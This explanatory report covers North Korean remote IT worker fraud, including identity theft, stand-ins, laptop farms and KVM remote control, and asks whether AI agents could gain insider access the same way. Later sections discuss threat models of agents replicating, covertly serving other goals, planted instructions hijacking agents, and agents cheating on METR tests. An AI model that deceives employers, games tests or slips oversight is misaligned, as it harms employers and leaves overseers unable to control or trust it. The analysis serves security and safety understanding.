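# Fraudulent remote worker schemes and what they suggest about AI agents gaining insider access

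## How fraudulent remote worker schemes operate

A fraudulent remote worker scheme is an organised effort to get people hired for remote jobs under false identities. The best-documented schemes serve the government of North Korea, which trains programmers, posts many of them to China and Russia, and keeps most of what they earn from companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. United Nations sanctions bar member states from letting North Koreans work, so the programmers pretend to be someone else when they apply. An employer who believes them gives them an account, a laptop and access to internal data. It is unclear how far the same method would work for an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a code editor.

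### The Wang case

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two New Jersey men for helping North Korean programmers pass as US residents. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison, and Zhenxing Wang received seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500, between about 2021 and October 2024. The North Korean government took in more than $5 million. The companies lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

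Kejia Wang managed the American side of the scheme. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet the people abroad, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He also supervised at least five people in the United States, including Zhenxing Wang, who kept hundreds of computers belonging to employers in their homes. These hosts attached KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) devices to the computers so that the programmers could control them from overseas. The two men also set up three shell companies, Hopana Tech, Tony WKJ and Independent Lab, to make the programmers appear to work for real American businesses. The companies had no staff and did no business, but employers paid millions of dollars into their bank accounts, and much of that money went to the people abroad. The two men and four other Americans earned nearly $700,000 in total.

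The group sent files overseas as well as wages. Between January and April 2024, someone in the overseas part of the group accessed the laptop and files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. They took technical data marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. A damages figure based on legal fees and network repairs is a poor measure of this kind of loss.

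### Who does what, and what the employer sees

Prosecutors and investigators describe a similar division of labour across cases. The operative does the job, or is meant to, under a false identity. A facilitator lives in the employer's country and provides an address, a bank account, a name or a physical presence. A stand-in takes the operative's place at an interview, a meeting or a check, and facilitators often double as stand-ins. Operatives work in teams, each with a manager who must ensure that every member brings in at least $10,000 a month and has the identity papers and payment accounts to do it, according to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks sanctions on North Korea.

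Operatives first need a name that will pass a background check. They steal some names, buy or rent others, and borrow a few from owners who agree to it. A Maryland man, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, pleaded guilty in 2025 to letting North Korean workers use his identity for 13 jobs, after someone approached him in a video game. The Fortune article *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) describes his case and that of Aidan Raney, a security investigator who posed as a willing accomplice. Raney dealt with three or four men who all called themselves Ben. They padded his résumé, altered his photograph and sent his details to recruiters, but kept the persona close to his real life so that it would pass background checks. A willingly lent identity is probably the hardest kind for an employer to catch, because the records belong to a real person who will confirm them.

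The employer first sees a résumé, usually a good one, and sometimes receives a great many. WIRED's *North Korea Stole Your Job* (2025) follows Simon Wijckmans, founder of the web security startup C.Side, who received more than 500 applications in a day for one developer post. Many of the candidates had taken the coding test through a virtual private network, which hides a computer's location. The FBI's October 2026 public notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, describes operatives paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as they can. References can also be fake. In late 2024, one operative ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and had some of them vouch for others, according to the security firm Mandiant's contribution to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

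In the interviews, Wijckmans met young men with Anglo-Saxon names, heavy accents, stock backgrounds and bad connections, who asked about little besides the salary. He could see messages scrolling in a chat window reflected in one candidate's glasses. None of these signs is proof by itself, and many honest applicants have an accent and poor internet. In other interviews, an accomplice sat in front of the camera while the operative moved the conversation to phone or chat, claiming technical trouble, or took control of the accomplice's computer to do the technical demonstration. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes this practice in a paper written for the Washington think tank CSIS by two researchers at South Korea's National Security Research Institute. Sometimes the employer notices nothing odd. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training,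 hired an operative in 2024 after a good video interview, a clean background check and a successful identity check.

The next step is paperwork, which in the United States includes Form I-9, where a new hire attests to having the right to work there. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman at the centre of one of the largest cases so far, handled these forms for operatives. In messages included in court documents, she told one operative that she had done her best to copy his signature. In 2023 she asked them to find somebody else to handle the physical forms, because she could go to federal prison for falsifying them. The employer sees only a completed form and perhaps an identity card held up to a camera. When a check must be done in person, a stand-in can go instead. WIRED reports that look-alikes have collected an ID card from an office or taken a drug test, and the FBI now lists urine tests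 and fingerprint submissions among the tasks operatives pay Americans to do.

The company then ships a laptop. The new hire typically asks for it to go somewhere other than the address on file, citing a sudden move or a sick relative. The new address is the facilitator's laptop farm, a home or office where the facilitator keeps employers' laptops running so that operatives abroad can use them. This way, the employer sees a company machine connecting from an ordinary house in the right country. To give the operative access, the facilitator either installs remote desktop software, of the kind help desks use, or plugs in a KVM device, which sends the laptop's screen image over the internet and feeds back the operative's keystrokes and mouse movements as if the operative were sitting at the laptop. A KVM device needs no new software on the laptop, but it leaves technical traces of its own.

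Agents who searched Chapman's house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops, with notes identifying the company and stolen identity that went with each. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). A single raid can shut down a farm that large, and the FBI has seen operatives move to more farms with fewer laptops in each. The latest seizures fit that pattern. In September 2026 agents went to more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, and the Justice Department (2026) reported seizing about 187 devices in its coordinated actions that autumn, fewer than five per address.

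Once the account works, the employer sees what it would see from any remote worker, which is code, chat messages and somebody in the meetings. WIRED describes a multinational that hired a remote engineer in the summer of 2022, whose manager rated him the most productive member of the team. After nearly a year, his colleagues surprised him with a birthday celebration on a video call, and he said it was not his birthday because he had forgotten the date in his own file. The security team investigated, found remote access tools on his computer and let him go. The company learned whom it had employed only when federal investigators found one of his pay stubs at Chapman's house. Facilitators help keep up the deception from day to day. One operative asked Chapman, with 20 minutes' notice, to join a laptop setup meeting because the laptop would have to restart several times and he could not manage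 that remotely.

The quality of the work varies widely. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, who has spoken to executives at 50 to 75 companies that hired North Koreans, told Gerut that some operatives perform well enough to recommend friends, or themselves under another name, for other jobs, while others hope only to collect a few paychecks before the company fires them. One company thought it had hired three people, but all three were personas of the same man. Operatives rely heavily on AI models to do the work, and the FBI finds that they increasingly pass whole assignments to freelancers, mostly in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary. As a result, the person the employer interviewed, the person named on the contract and the person writing the code may all be different people.

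Operatives' wages pass back through the same intermediaries. Chapman received the wages in her own bank accounts, forged signatures on payroll checks when companies sent paper ones, and transferred the money on. Employers reported much of the income to the tax and social security authorities under the names of the people whose identities the operatives were using. Gerut (2025), in *Arizona woman in North Korean IT workers scheme sentenced to 8.5 years*, reports that this left victims with false tax liabilities, and that the authorities refused one victim unemployment benefit because an operative was using the same Social Security number. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 percent of the revenue, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts an operative's own share at as little as 5 to 10 percent. PSCORE, a South Korean organisation that works with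 refugees, says operatives who miss their quotas face beatings or a forced return home.

### Theft, and extortion after discovery

An employer can lose data even when the operative doesn't intend to steal it. According to the FBI, most operatives must record their screens so that the scheme's managers can monitor their workday, and the recordings are stored on machines outside the company's control. For this reason, the FBI says operatives "almost always" take data out. Some go further and steal deliberately within days of starting. They download what they can, or plant malicious software, and quit.

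Fired operatives used to leave fairly quietly, offering references for their other personas in the hope that the same company would hire them again. Mandiant assessed for the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that extortion has become more frequent since late October 2024 and has reached larger companies. Recently fired operatives threaten to publish source code and other internal data or to give it to a competitor. In some cases, the threats have since become physical. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI on facilitators who made threats in person against companies that had removed operatives' accounts. The FBI told Gerut that it attributes the change to growing desperation, as publicity makes the operatives easier to spot.

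Sources disagree about how much of this was planned from the beginning. The Monitoring Team treats the operatives as one arm of North Korea's hacking programme. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea specialists 38 North, objects that the team conflates earning wages with stealing and never settles which is the operatives' main task. Its example is Munchables, an online game from which people who were probably IT workers took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency in 2024. They then struggled to move the money off the network where it was held and showed little skill at laundering. 38 North takes this as a sign that they were software developers who saw an opening rather than a trained hacking unit. That interpretation seems right for many of the known placements, in which operatives stayed for 10, 12 or 18 months and drew their pay. It should reassure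 employers only a little, because the operatives have the same access in either case, and a wage earner who loses the job has a reason to use it.

### How large the schemes are

The firmest numbers come from court cases. Chapman's operatives used 68 stolen identities to get work at 309 US businesses and earned $17.1 million. In the newest case, which has led to charges but no verdict yet, prosecutors say two Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, helped operatives earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states.

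| Case | Identities | US companies | Revenue | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, about 2021 to 2024 | at least 80 | more than 100 | more than $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Chapman, 2020 to 2023 | 68 | 309 | $17.1 million | about $55,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena, 2019 to 2026 (alleged) | no public figure | about 70 | more than $3 million | about $43,000 |

The averages are close together, and they are low for American software jobs. Nike, one of the few victims to identify itself, paid an operative in Chapman's network about $75,000 over five months. At that rate, $50,000 is between three and four months' pay. Either most placements ended quickly, or many were small contracts. Year-long infiltrations are probably not typical.

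Estimates of North Korea's total revenue from these schemes are much less certain. The most widely used figure is "nearly $800 million in 2024", from the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, which gives no method for it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, to which the United States belongs, had earlier estimated revenue for the same year at $350 million to $800 million, a modest fall from the year before. The Treasury's figure is at the top of that range. An earlier panel of United Nations experts estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. Gerut reports an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. A single year at $800 million would account for most of even the $1 billion.

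The Monitoring Team's other figures allow a rough check of its revenue estimate. The team counts 1,000 to 2,000 operatives abroad in early 2025 and 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea, and estimates that operatives in both groups earn an average of about $10,000 a month each. Together they would earn roughly $175 million to $385 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the team's revenue range. To reach the top of the range, $800 million, each of 3,200 operatives would have to earn $250,000 a year. The team calls its headcount conservative, and subcontracted jobs or stolen cryptocurrency could account for some of the gap. Still, the lower half of the range looks better supported than the upper half, and $800 million is best treated as a ceiling.

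Prosecutors have traced only a small part of the money. The three cases in the table add up to about $25 million over some seven years, a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single year. Victims also have good reasons to keep quiet. A company that admits to hiring an operative risks its reputation and its customers, and it may have broken sanctions law even if nobody there knew, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. Most public knowledge of the schemes comes from the ones that failed, which may well have been less skillfully run.

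Some accounts of operatives getting into US federal agencies go further than the evidence supports. Chapman's operatives tried for jobs at two agencies, and the IRS describes those attempts as "generally unsuccessful". Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025) reports that a senior FBI official said in June 2025 that operatives had got into at least one government contractor. A contractor's staff can have a good deal of access to an agency's systems, so it may matter little in practice whether the contractor or the agency hired them. But there appears to be no first-hand source for a hire by an agency itself, and it should not count as established until a prosecutor or the agency publicly confirms it.

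### From the 2022 advisory to the 2026 raids

In 2017, two United Nations Security Council resolutions closed off legal employment abroad for North Koreans. One barred work permits, and the other required states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. By about then, operatives had begun to appear on freelance platforms under false profiles. Much of their work was ordinary software development, which delayed recognition of the threat. The pandemic then multiplied the number of remote jobs.

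In May 2022, the FBI and the US Treasury and State Departments issued the first broad public warning, an advisory for employers. They said a single operative could earn up to $300,000 a year. The United States and South Korea issued joint guidance in October 2023. In March 2024, the Justice Department and the FBI started an enforcement initiative aimed at facilitators inside the United States and their laptop farms.

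In January 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of two North Koreans, a Mexican and two Americans (*Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted*). The Americans had allegedly run several fake staffing companies for six years and placed operatives in at least 64 businesses. In June the department announced actions in 16 states, including the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers. Chapman received her sentence of eight and a half years in July. In November the department announced five more guilty pleas and moved to confiscate over $15 million in virtual currency that North Korean hackers had stolen. In March 2026 the Treasury sanctioned six people and two organisations, including the head of a Vietnamese company who had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans. The Wang sentences followed in April, and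 eleven governments issued a joint alert in July. In October the Justice Department announced two arrests, the Texas searches and charges against 14 people.

Nearly everyone who has gone to prison in these cases is a facilitator. Eight people indicted in the Wang case are still at large, with a US reward of up to $5 million, and the FBI complains that China and Russia know about the operatives on their soil and do not enforce the sanctions against them. Enforcement has thus made it riskier for Americans to help but has done little to reduce the supply of operatives. Some operatives turned towards Europe in the second half of 2024 as US pressure grew, according to an analysis published by CSIS.

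### Fraud without a state behind it

North Korea is the only country the FBI has found putting state resources into this kind of employment fraud, but private criminals supply some of the services behind it. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who was sentenced to five years in February 2026, ran a website where overseas IT workers could buy or rent stolen American identities. He managed as many as 871 identities, paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers, and arranged ways for his clients to move their pay abroad, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. North Koreans used his service to get work at 40 US companies. Didenko did it for the fees, and everything he sold would also have been useful to a customer without government backing.

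Freelancers who sit interviews or do the coding for a cut of the salary also take part in employment fraud for wages, and some may not know who they are working for. An employer who discovers one of them often cannot tell whether a state is involved. There is little public evidence on schemes with no North Korean link. That may partly be because sanctions and weapons funding draw federal prosecutors to the North Korean cases, while a private impostor is more likely to lose the job without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

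### Insiders and AI agents

An insider is anyone or anything to whom an organisation has given working access to its systems. The contract, the salary and the face on the video call matter for security because they lead to that access. Unlike an intruder who guesses a password, an operative becomes an insider when the employer activates the account, even though the employer meant it for someone else. The law may well still treat the operative's use of the account as unauthorised, as prosecutors did with the defence contractor's files in the Wang case.

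The definition includes the word "anything" because software can hold an account too. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do about it, whereas an AI agent's output goes to a program that treats some of it as instructions to open a page, send a message or run code. The program carries out each step and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step, until the model finishes the task or somebody stops it. An agent with a login to a company's code or email is an insider, just as a contractor is. A company might knowingly give the agent that login, or the agent might get it under a human name, as the operatives do.

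## Three views of what the schemes foretell about AI agents

There are three main views of what remote worker schemes foretell about AI agents. The preview view is that agents will one day get hired much as operatives do now. The tool view is that people will keep running the schemes with AI's help. The open-access view is that hiring fraud is the wrong thing to watch, because companies already give agents accounts voluntarily. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and some of those quoted below were writing about AI in general, not about the schemes.

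### The schemes as a preview

A remote employer judges a new hire by documents, video and completed work. The operatives have shown that all three can look right even when the person is not who they claim to be. AI models can write the résumé, the messages and the code, and other software can generate a face and a voice. One AI agent has already applied for 278 jobs. On the preview view, the same hiring process might eventually let in an AI applicant with no human operating it.

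The general argument is older than most of the public evidence about the schemes. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made it in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do", and asked what would happen if many copies of it worked together against people. He left aside why they would do that, and his argument did not require any copy to be cleverer than a person. He was worried about how many copies there could be. He assumed that training the system would take about 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each.

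Copies of an AI that can do skilled remote work can also earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky thought they could recruit human allies through honest promises, deception or blackmail, and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names. These allies would do for the AI roughly what a facilitator does for an operative. In a footnote, he added that an AI might simply pose as a customer, since nobody has to rent a server in person. But Karnofsky called this part of the essay speculative, and he had no example of an AI system maintaining such an arrangement with human allies.

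METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, made a similar idea testable. In 2023 it described agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets out the steps. The agent makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on computing power that can run more copies. This counts as replication even if the agent does not steal its own model from the developer. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR saw no decisive barrier to agents earning money and multiplying in this way. The argument most resembles the schemes when the agent earns money through freelance work, because many operatives also started out on freelance platforms.

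In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that an AI agent released without safeguards could copy the methods of rogue states, and they give North Korea as their example. They mean its hacking and cryptocurrency theft, not its remote workers. This is a slight problem for the preview view, because an agent able to steal millions in cryptocurrency would have little reason to apply for a salaried job.

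Agents have become much more capable since Karnofsky and METR made these arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete half of software tasks that take about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while autonomous replication seemed to require completing tasks that take weeks. By May 2026 researchers had shown agents copying themselves in tests, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. At that rate, task length would reach about 36 hours, most of a working week, by December 2026. The paper also notes that an agent acting on its own initiative faces extra barriers. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects.

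These results show much more about whether agents can copy themselves than about whether they can earn money. A virus that takes over other people's computers needs neither wages nor an employer's trust. None of this work shows an agent holding a job under a false name for months, which is what an operative has to do. The preview view also tends to leave out the physical side of a remote job. Even if software supplies the documents, the video and the work, somebody else still has to handle the laptop, the bank account and any fingerprint check.

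### AI as a tool of human crews

Operatives already use AI at nearly every stage. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes generative AI as playing an "integral role" in how North Koreans get remote technical jobs and hold several at once. Okta, which sells identity management software, studied the online services that known operatives used.

Microsoft gave more detail in a March 2026 assessment of how attackers use AI. Members of a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet asked AI models to list names that suited a particular nationality and to summarize the skills listed in job advertisements. They used a face-swapping app to put operatives' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Sometimes they put slightly different versions of one AI-generated photograph on several résumés,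 a pattern recruiters can look for. Once hired, they used AI models to draft replies to colleagues, keep their tone consistent and answer technical questions on unfamiliar subjects.

In all of these examples, a person decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Microsoft found the same in most malicious uses of AI: people kept control of the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy. It had seen attackers experiment with agents but not yet use them on a large scale, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. One exception was Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, which had used agents for a whole chain of work, from building fake company websites to testing malicious software.

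Part of the case for expecting people to stay in charge does not depend on the limits of today's AI. Someone has to want the money, and someone has to act as the facilitator, which Christina Chapman could do because she had a legal identity and a house in Arizona. A crew could replace the operative at the keyboard with an agent and keep everyone else. The employer would then face the same organisation with a smaller wage bill, and the police could still find the facilitator by tracing the laptop.

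An agent working for itself would also have trouble covering its costs. It must pay for the computing power it runs on, and a strong model is expensive to run without a large company's economies of scale. It would have to bid for that computing power against companies and governments with better models and more money, and compete with them to sell its work. People with ordinary AI subscriptions do not find it easy to live off an agent's earnings, and an agent with no backer and no legal identity should find it harder.

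This is a good reason to doubt that self-supporting agents would multiply into the millions, but a weaker reason to doubt that one of them could support itself with a salaried job. The employer pays what it would pay a person, and the average placement in the big court cases brought in around $50,000, so the agent only has to cost less than that to run. It also doesn't have to beat the large companies to stay in business. It might keep operating on a small scale, and be quite hard to shut down completely, without controlling much computing power.

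Evidence published since March puts the tool view to a harder test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild it if they were. A Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen agents that gathered material from public websites on a schedule, with no person involved between runs.

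People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also points out that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Microsoft's view that people set the aims has held up well, but its view that agents were too unreliable for large-scale use now looks out of date, at least for hacking. Anthropic's cases don't show how common any of this is, because it picked the most notable and novel ones it had found and mostly sees what people do with its own models.

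The only case in Anthropic's section on scams and fraud concerns dating, not jobs. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Anthropic's model Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, or roughly 90 per user. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, and mixed their profiles in with the others. These recruits took live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do, and this persuaded users that the apps were genuine. A smaller AI model suggested the recruits' replies.

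The work was divided much as it is in a remote worker scheme, with software handling the volume and a person appearing when somebody wants proof. The studio had an easier job than an operative does, because it controlled the app as well as the personas, and its users could not insist on seeing identity documents. Ninety messages are also far less of a test than a year of meetings with the same colleagues. Still, the case partly supports both views. People set the aims and collected the money, which fits the tool view, but a fairly small number of them were enough to make thousands of personas believable.

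### Access without a false identity

An AI agent can become an insider without a false name, because a company can give it an account under its own. Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made this argument in January 2026. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) summarises her view that agents can act as de facto insiders once a company builds them into its work and gives them authority. Whitmore calls one version of this the "superuser problem", in which an agent gains wide access to a company's systems without proper oversight. Her colleague Helmut Reisinger, who runs the company's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, goes further. Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider* reports the company's position that agents may pose a greater insider threat than people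 do.

Much of this access comes from employees who want to get on with their work. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, the head of security at the grocery delivery company Instacart describes users who get tired of approving an agent's every step and tell it, "Okay, stop asking for permission. Just do what's helpful." Users also give agents their own full permissions, so the agents can reach whatever they can. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents*, employees now set up agents that inherit company access and keep running after the original request, often with no central list of them. In *AI Agent Security Risks*, the security firm Huntress reports finding some agents with permissions like an administrator's.

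Hiring fraud requires a convincing identity and a willing facilitator, while an AI agent may need only one employee to click "approve" to gain access. An outsider who wants the company's data can then try to take over the agent by planting instructions in something it will read. Karnofsky's essay, usually read as a warning about AI systems that escape, contains a similar idea. In the scenario he thought most likely, companies themselves deploy enormous numbers of AI systems, which keep up the appearance of working for them while doing something else.

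Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Huntress all sell products for this problem, which is a reason to discount any claim that agents are now worse than human insiders. The weakness of the numbers is another. SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would use task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. This forecast is about software features and doesn't measure how much those agents can access. The basic point holds even if there are very few such agents.

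The more serious objection is that open access and a false hire are useful to different people. A company that knowingly deploys an agent can record what it does, narrow its permissions or switch it off, while a company that has unknowingly hired an operative does not know it needs to do any of this. The difference shrinks when employees set up agents without telling anyone. Open access also earns no salary, so it does not help a crew that wants wages. And a company that keeps agents away from its most sensitive systems may still hire a remote engineer to work on those systems, so a false hire could still be worthwhile for someone who wants to get into that company.

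### Four cases, and whose goal each one serves

People who disagree about agents getting jobs are sometimes picturing different arrangements. Four of these differ in the obstacles they face and the checks that are useful.

| Case | Who appears before the employer | Who does the work | Whose goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted impostor | An operative or a stand-in, using AI | The operative, using AI | A criminal's |
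| Secret delegation | The person who was hired | An AI agent | A user's: the hire's own |
| Agent with paid helpers | People whom the agent pays | The agent | A user's or a criminal's, conceivably the agent's own |
| Agent alone | A synthetic face and voice, or nobody | The agent | A user's or a criminal's, conceivably the agent's own |

The assisted impostor is today's North Korean operative, who works as part of a crew. The crew wants wages, data or both, and uses an AI model as one of its tools.

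In secret delegation, someone gets a job, perhaps honestly and under their own name, and then has an AI agent do it without telling the employer. They may want the salary without the work, or several salaries at once. If a crew placed them there, the goal is again criminal. Operatives already pass whole assignments to freelancers abroad, and an agent would be a cheaper subcontractor. Identity proofing (checking that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it) would not flag an honest applicant who later did this, so the employer would have a second insider, the agent, that it never checked.

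An agent with paid helpers would apply for the job and do the work itself, and pay people for the parts that need a body or a legal identity. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents can already hire people through online labour platforms, and that responsibility becomes blurred when a user instructs an agent and the agent instructs a worker. The worker may not know what the whole job is for. There is a market for the help an agent would need. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where agents can hire people, found four postings seeking someone to represent another person's professional identity. One offered a native English speaker $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to take all the interviews and handle daily communication with the team. A related posting from the same client drew 72 applications. A human impostor could have written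 the same advertisement, so it shows that willing helpers exist but not whether an agent has ever hired one to get a job.

An agent that works alone has no accomplice, paid or unpaid, but it may still serve someone else's goal. A criminal could start the agent and collect its wages, or a user could tell it to earn money. The goal is the agent's own only if no user or developer asked for it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives one account of how that might happen. Developers reward AI models for solving problems by any means available, or at least for appearing to have solved them, and METR found in May 2026 that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking a salary, though, and fraud may be more likely to arise from a user's goal. An agent told to earn money might invent an identity because an application form requires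 one, even if its user never suggested doing so.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on four questions. One is whether an AI agent could win a job offer, which requires passing live interviews as well as written applications. According to the preview view, an agent eventually could, while according to the tool view, a person will continue to appear on camera.

They also differ on whether an agent could do the job well enough to keep it. A thief would need only a few days of good work, but a crew that lives on wages needs months of acceptable work, which includes attending meetings and staying consistent with what the new hire has already told colleagues. Secret delegation depends most on the agent's ability to keep the job, because the person has already been offered it.

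The tool view looks strongest on the need for identity papers, a bank account and human help. If an agent cannot get these by itself, it will not get far alone in a normal hiring process. Paid helpers might fill the gap, and then it matters how many an agent needs and how much they would have to know.

An agent might not need to be hired to become an insider if companies grant access freely enough. It would not receive a salary, though, which was the main goal for most of the crews in the court cases.

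## Whether an AI agent could win a job offer

Getting a remote job usually takes a written application and at least one live interview. AI models already do much of the writing for the people running these schemes, and one agent has sent out hundreds of applications by itself. Interviews are a bigger obstacle because the applicant has to appear on video and talk. In the documented cases, a person has always done this, sometimes with an altered face and voice.

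### Thousands of applications for each offer

The best figures on how often operatives succeed come from one North Korean cell. In June 2025 a man calling himself Joseph applied for a job as an AI architect at Nisos, an American company that investigates employment fraud. Nisos suspected him, gave him a fake contract and sent him a laptop fitted with spyware. He used the laptop to log into his personal Google account, where he had stored the password to the cell's server on Discord, a group chat service. The cell logged every application, interview, rejection and offer on the server and ranked its members on a leaderboard, according to *The Cell* (2026) by Rubrik, a data security company that co-produces a podcast about the case.

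Nisos (2026) counted up to 22 operatives in the cell. They won at least 76 job offers from US companies between December 2024 and September 2025.

| | Total | Per operative | Per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | about 2,200 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | about 285 |
| Offers | 76 | 3.5 | 1 |

The operatives got an interview from about one application in eight, but an offer from only one interview in 285. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives 0.35 percent as the share of applications that ended in an offer, but that is the share of interviews. The share of applications is about 0.05 percent.

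How bad this record is depends on what the cell logged as an interview, which Nisos does not define in its public summaries. The cell seems to have counted loosely. The member at the top of the leaderboard had 5,781 interviews from 26,688 applications, or 21 interviews a day over nine months, weekends included. Rubrik writes that Nisos watched the cell send 160,000 applications between June and September alone. If the interviews were bunched in the same way, the top member had more than 40 a day, which is more than one person could do. The log may include short calls from recruiters, automated screening rounds and invitations that nobody took up, or several people may have worked under one name. The members also had a reason to exaggerate, since their managers tracked these numbers.

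The average, about five interviews per operative per working day, is easier to believe. It fits a remark by Nisos's chief technology officer, Jared Hudson, that the operatives "attended interviews all day every day", which Slashdot's *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam* quotes from NBC News. Even if only a quarter of the logged interviews were real conversations with an employer, the cell needed about 70 such conversations for each offer.

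Odds like these can be enough to support a crew. If the cell had the usual quota of $10,000 a month for each operative, it needed about $2 million over the nine months, or $26,000 per offer. The jobs it pursued paid between about $55,000 and $230,000 a year, so an average placement had to last between six weeks and six months to meet that quota. Some ended much sooner, and members would announce on Discord that a colleague had got his "dream job", then report a few days later that he had lost it.

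Crews now use software for much of the application process. Okta found them using AI services that fill in application forms, track each candidate's progress, test résumés against employers' screening programs and revise them to score better. It also found them using recruiters' own tools, and suspects that they post fake job advertisements to collect honest applicants' résumés and learn from them. Okta could see which services the crews logged into but not what they did there, so some of this is a guess based on what the services offer. Crews also pay freelancers to apply by hand.

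*We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, by Andrew Losowsky, an editor at the news site The Markup, describes an employer's experience of suspicious applications. The site advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications in 12 hours. Applicants with different names shared phone numbers and email addresses. Many explained why they wanted the job in nearly the same four sentences, and one claimed to have built The Markup's own website. Within a day, Losowsky took the advertisement off three job boards and looked for candidates through the site's own contacts. After that, few suspicious applications arrived.

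If many employers did the same, applying in bulk would stop working for both crews and agents. This would probably be a bigger obstacle for an agent, because it has no former colleagues to recommend it, while operatives can vouch for each other's personas.

### An agent that applied for 278 jobs

An agent can also apply for jobs without a crew behind it. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* describes an early 2026 experiment by Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, which works on authentication for agents. Botero was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and he named his agent Octavius Fabrius.

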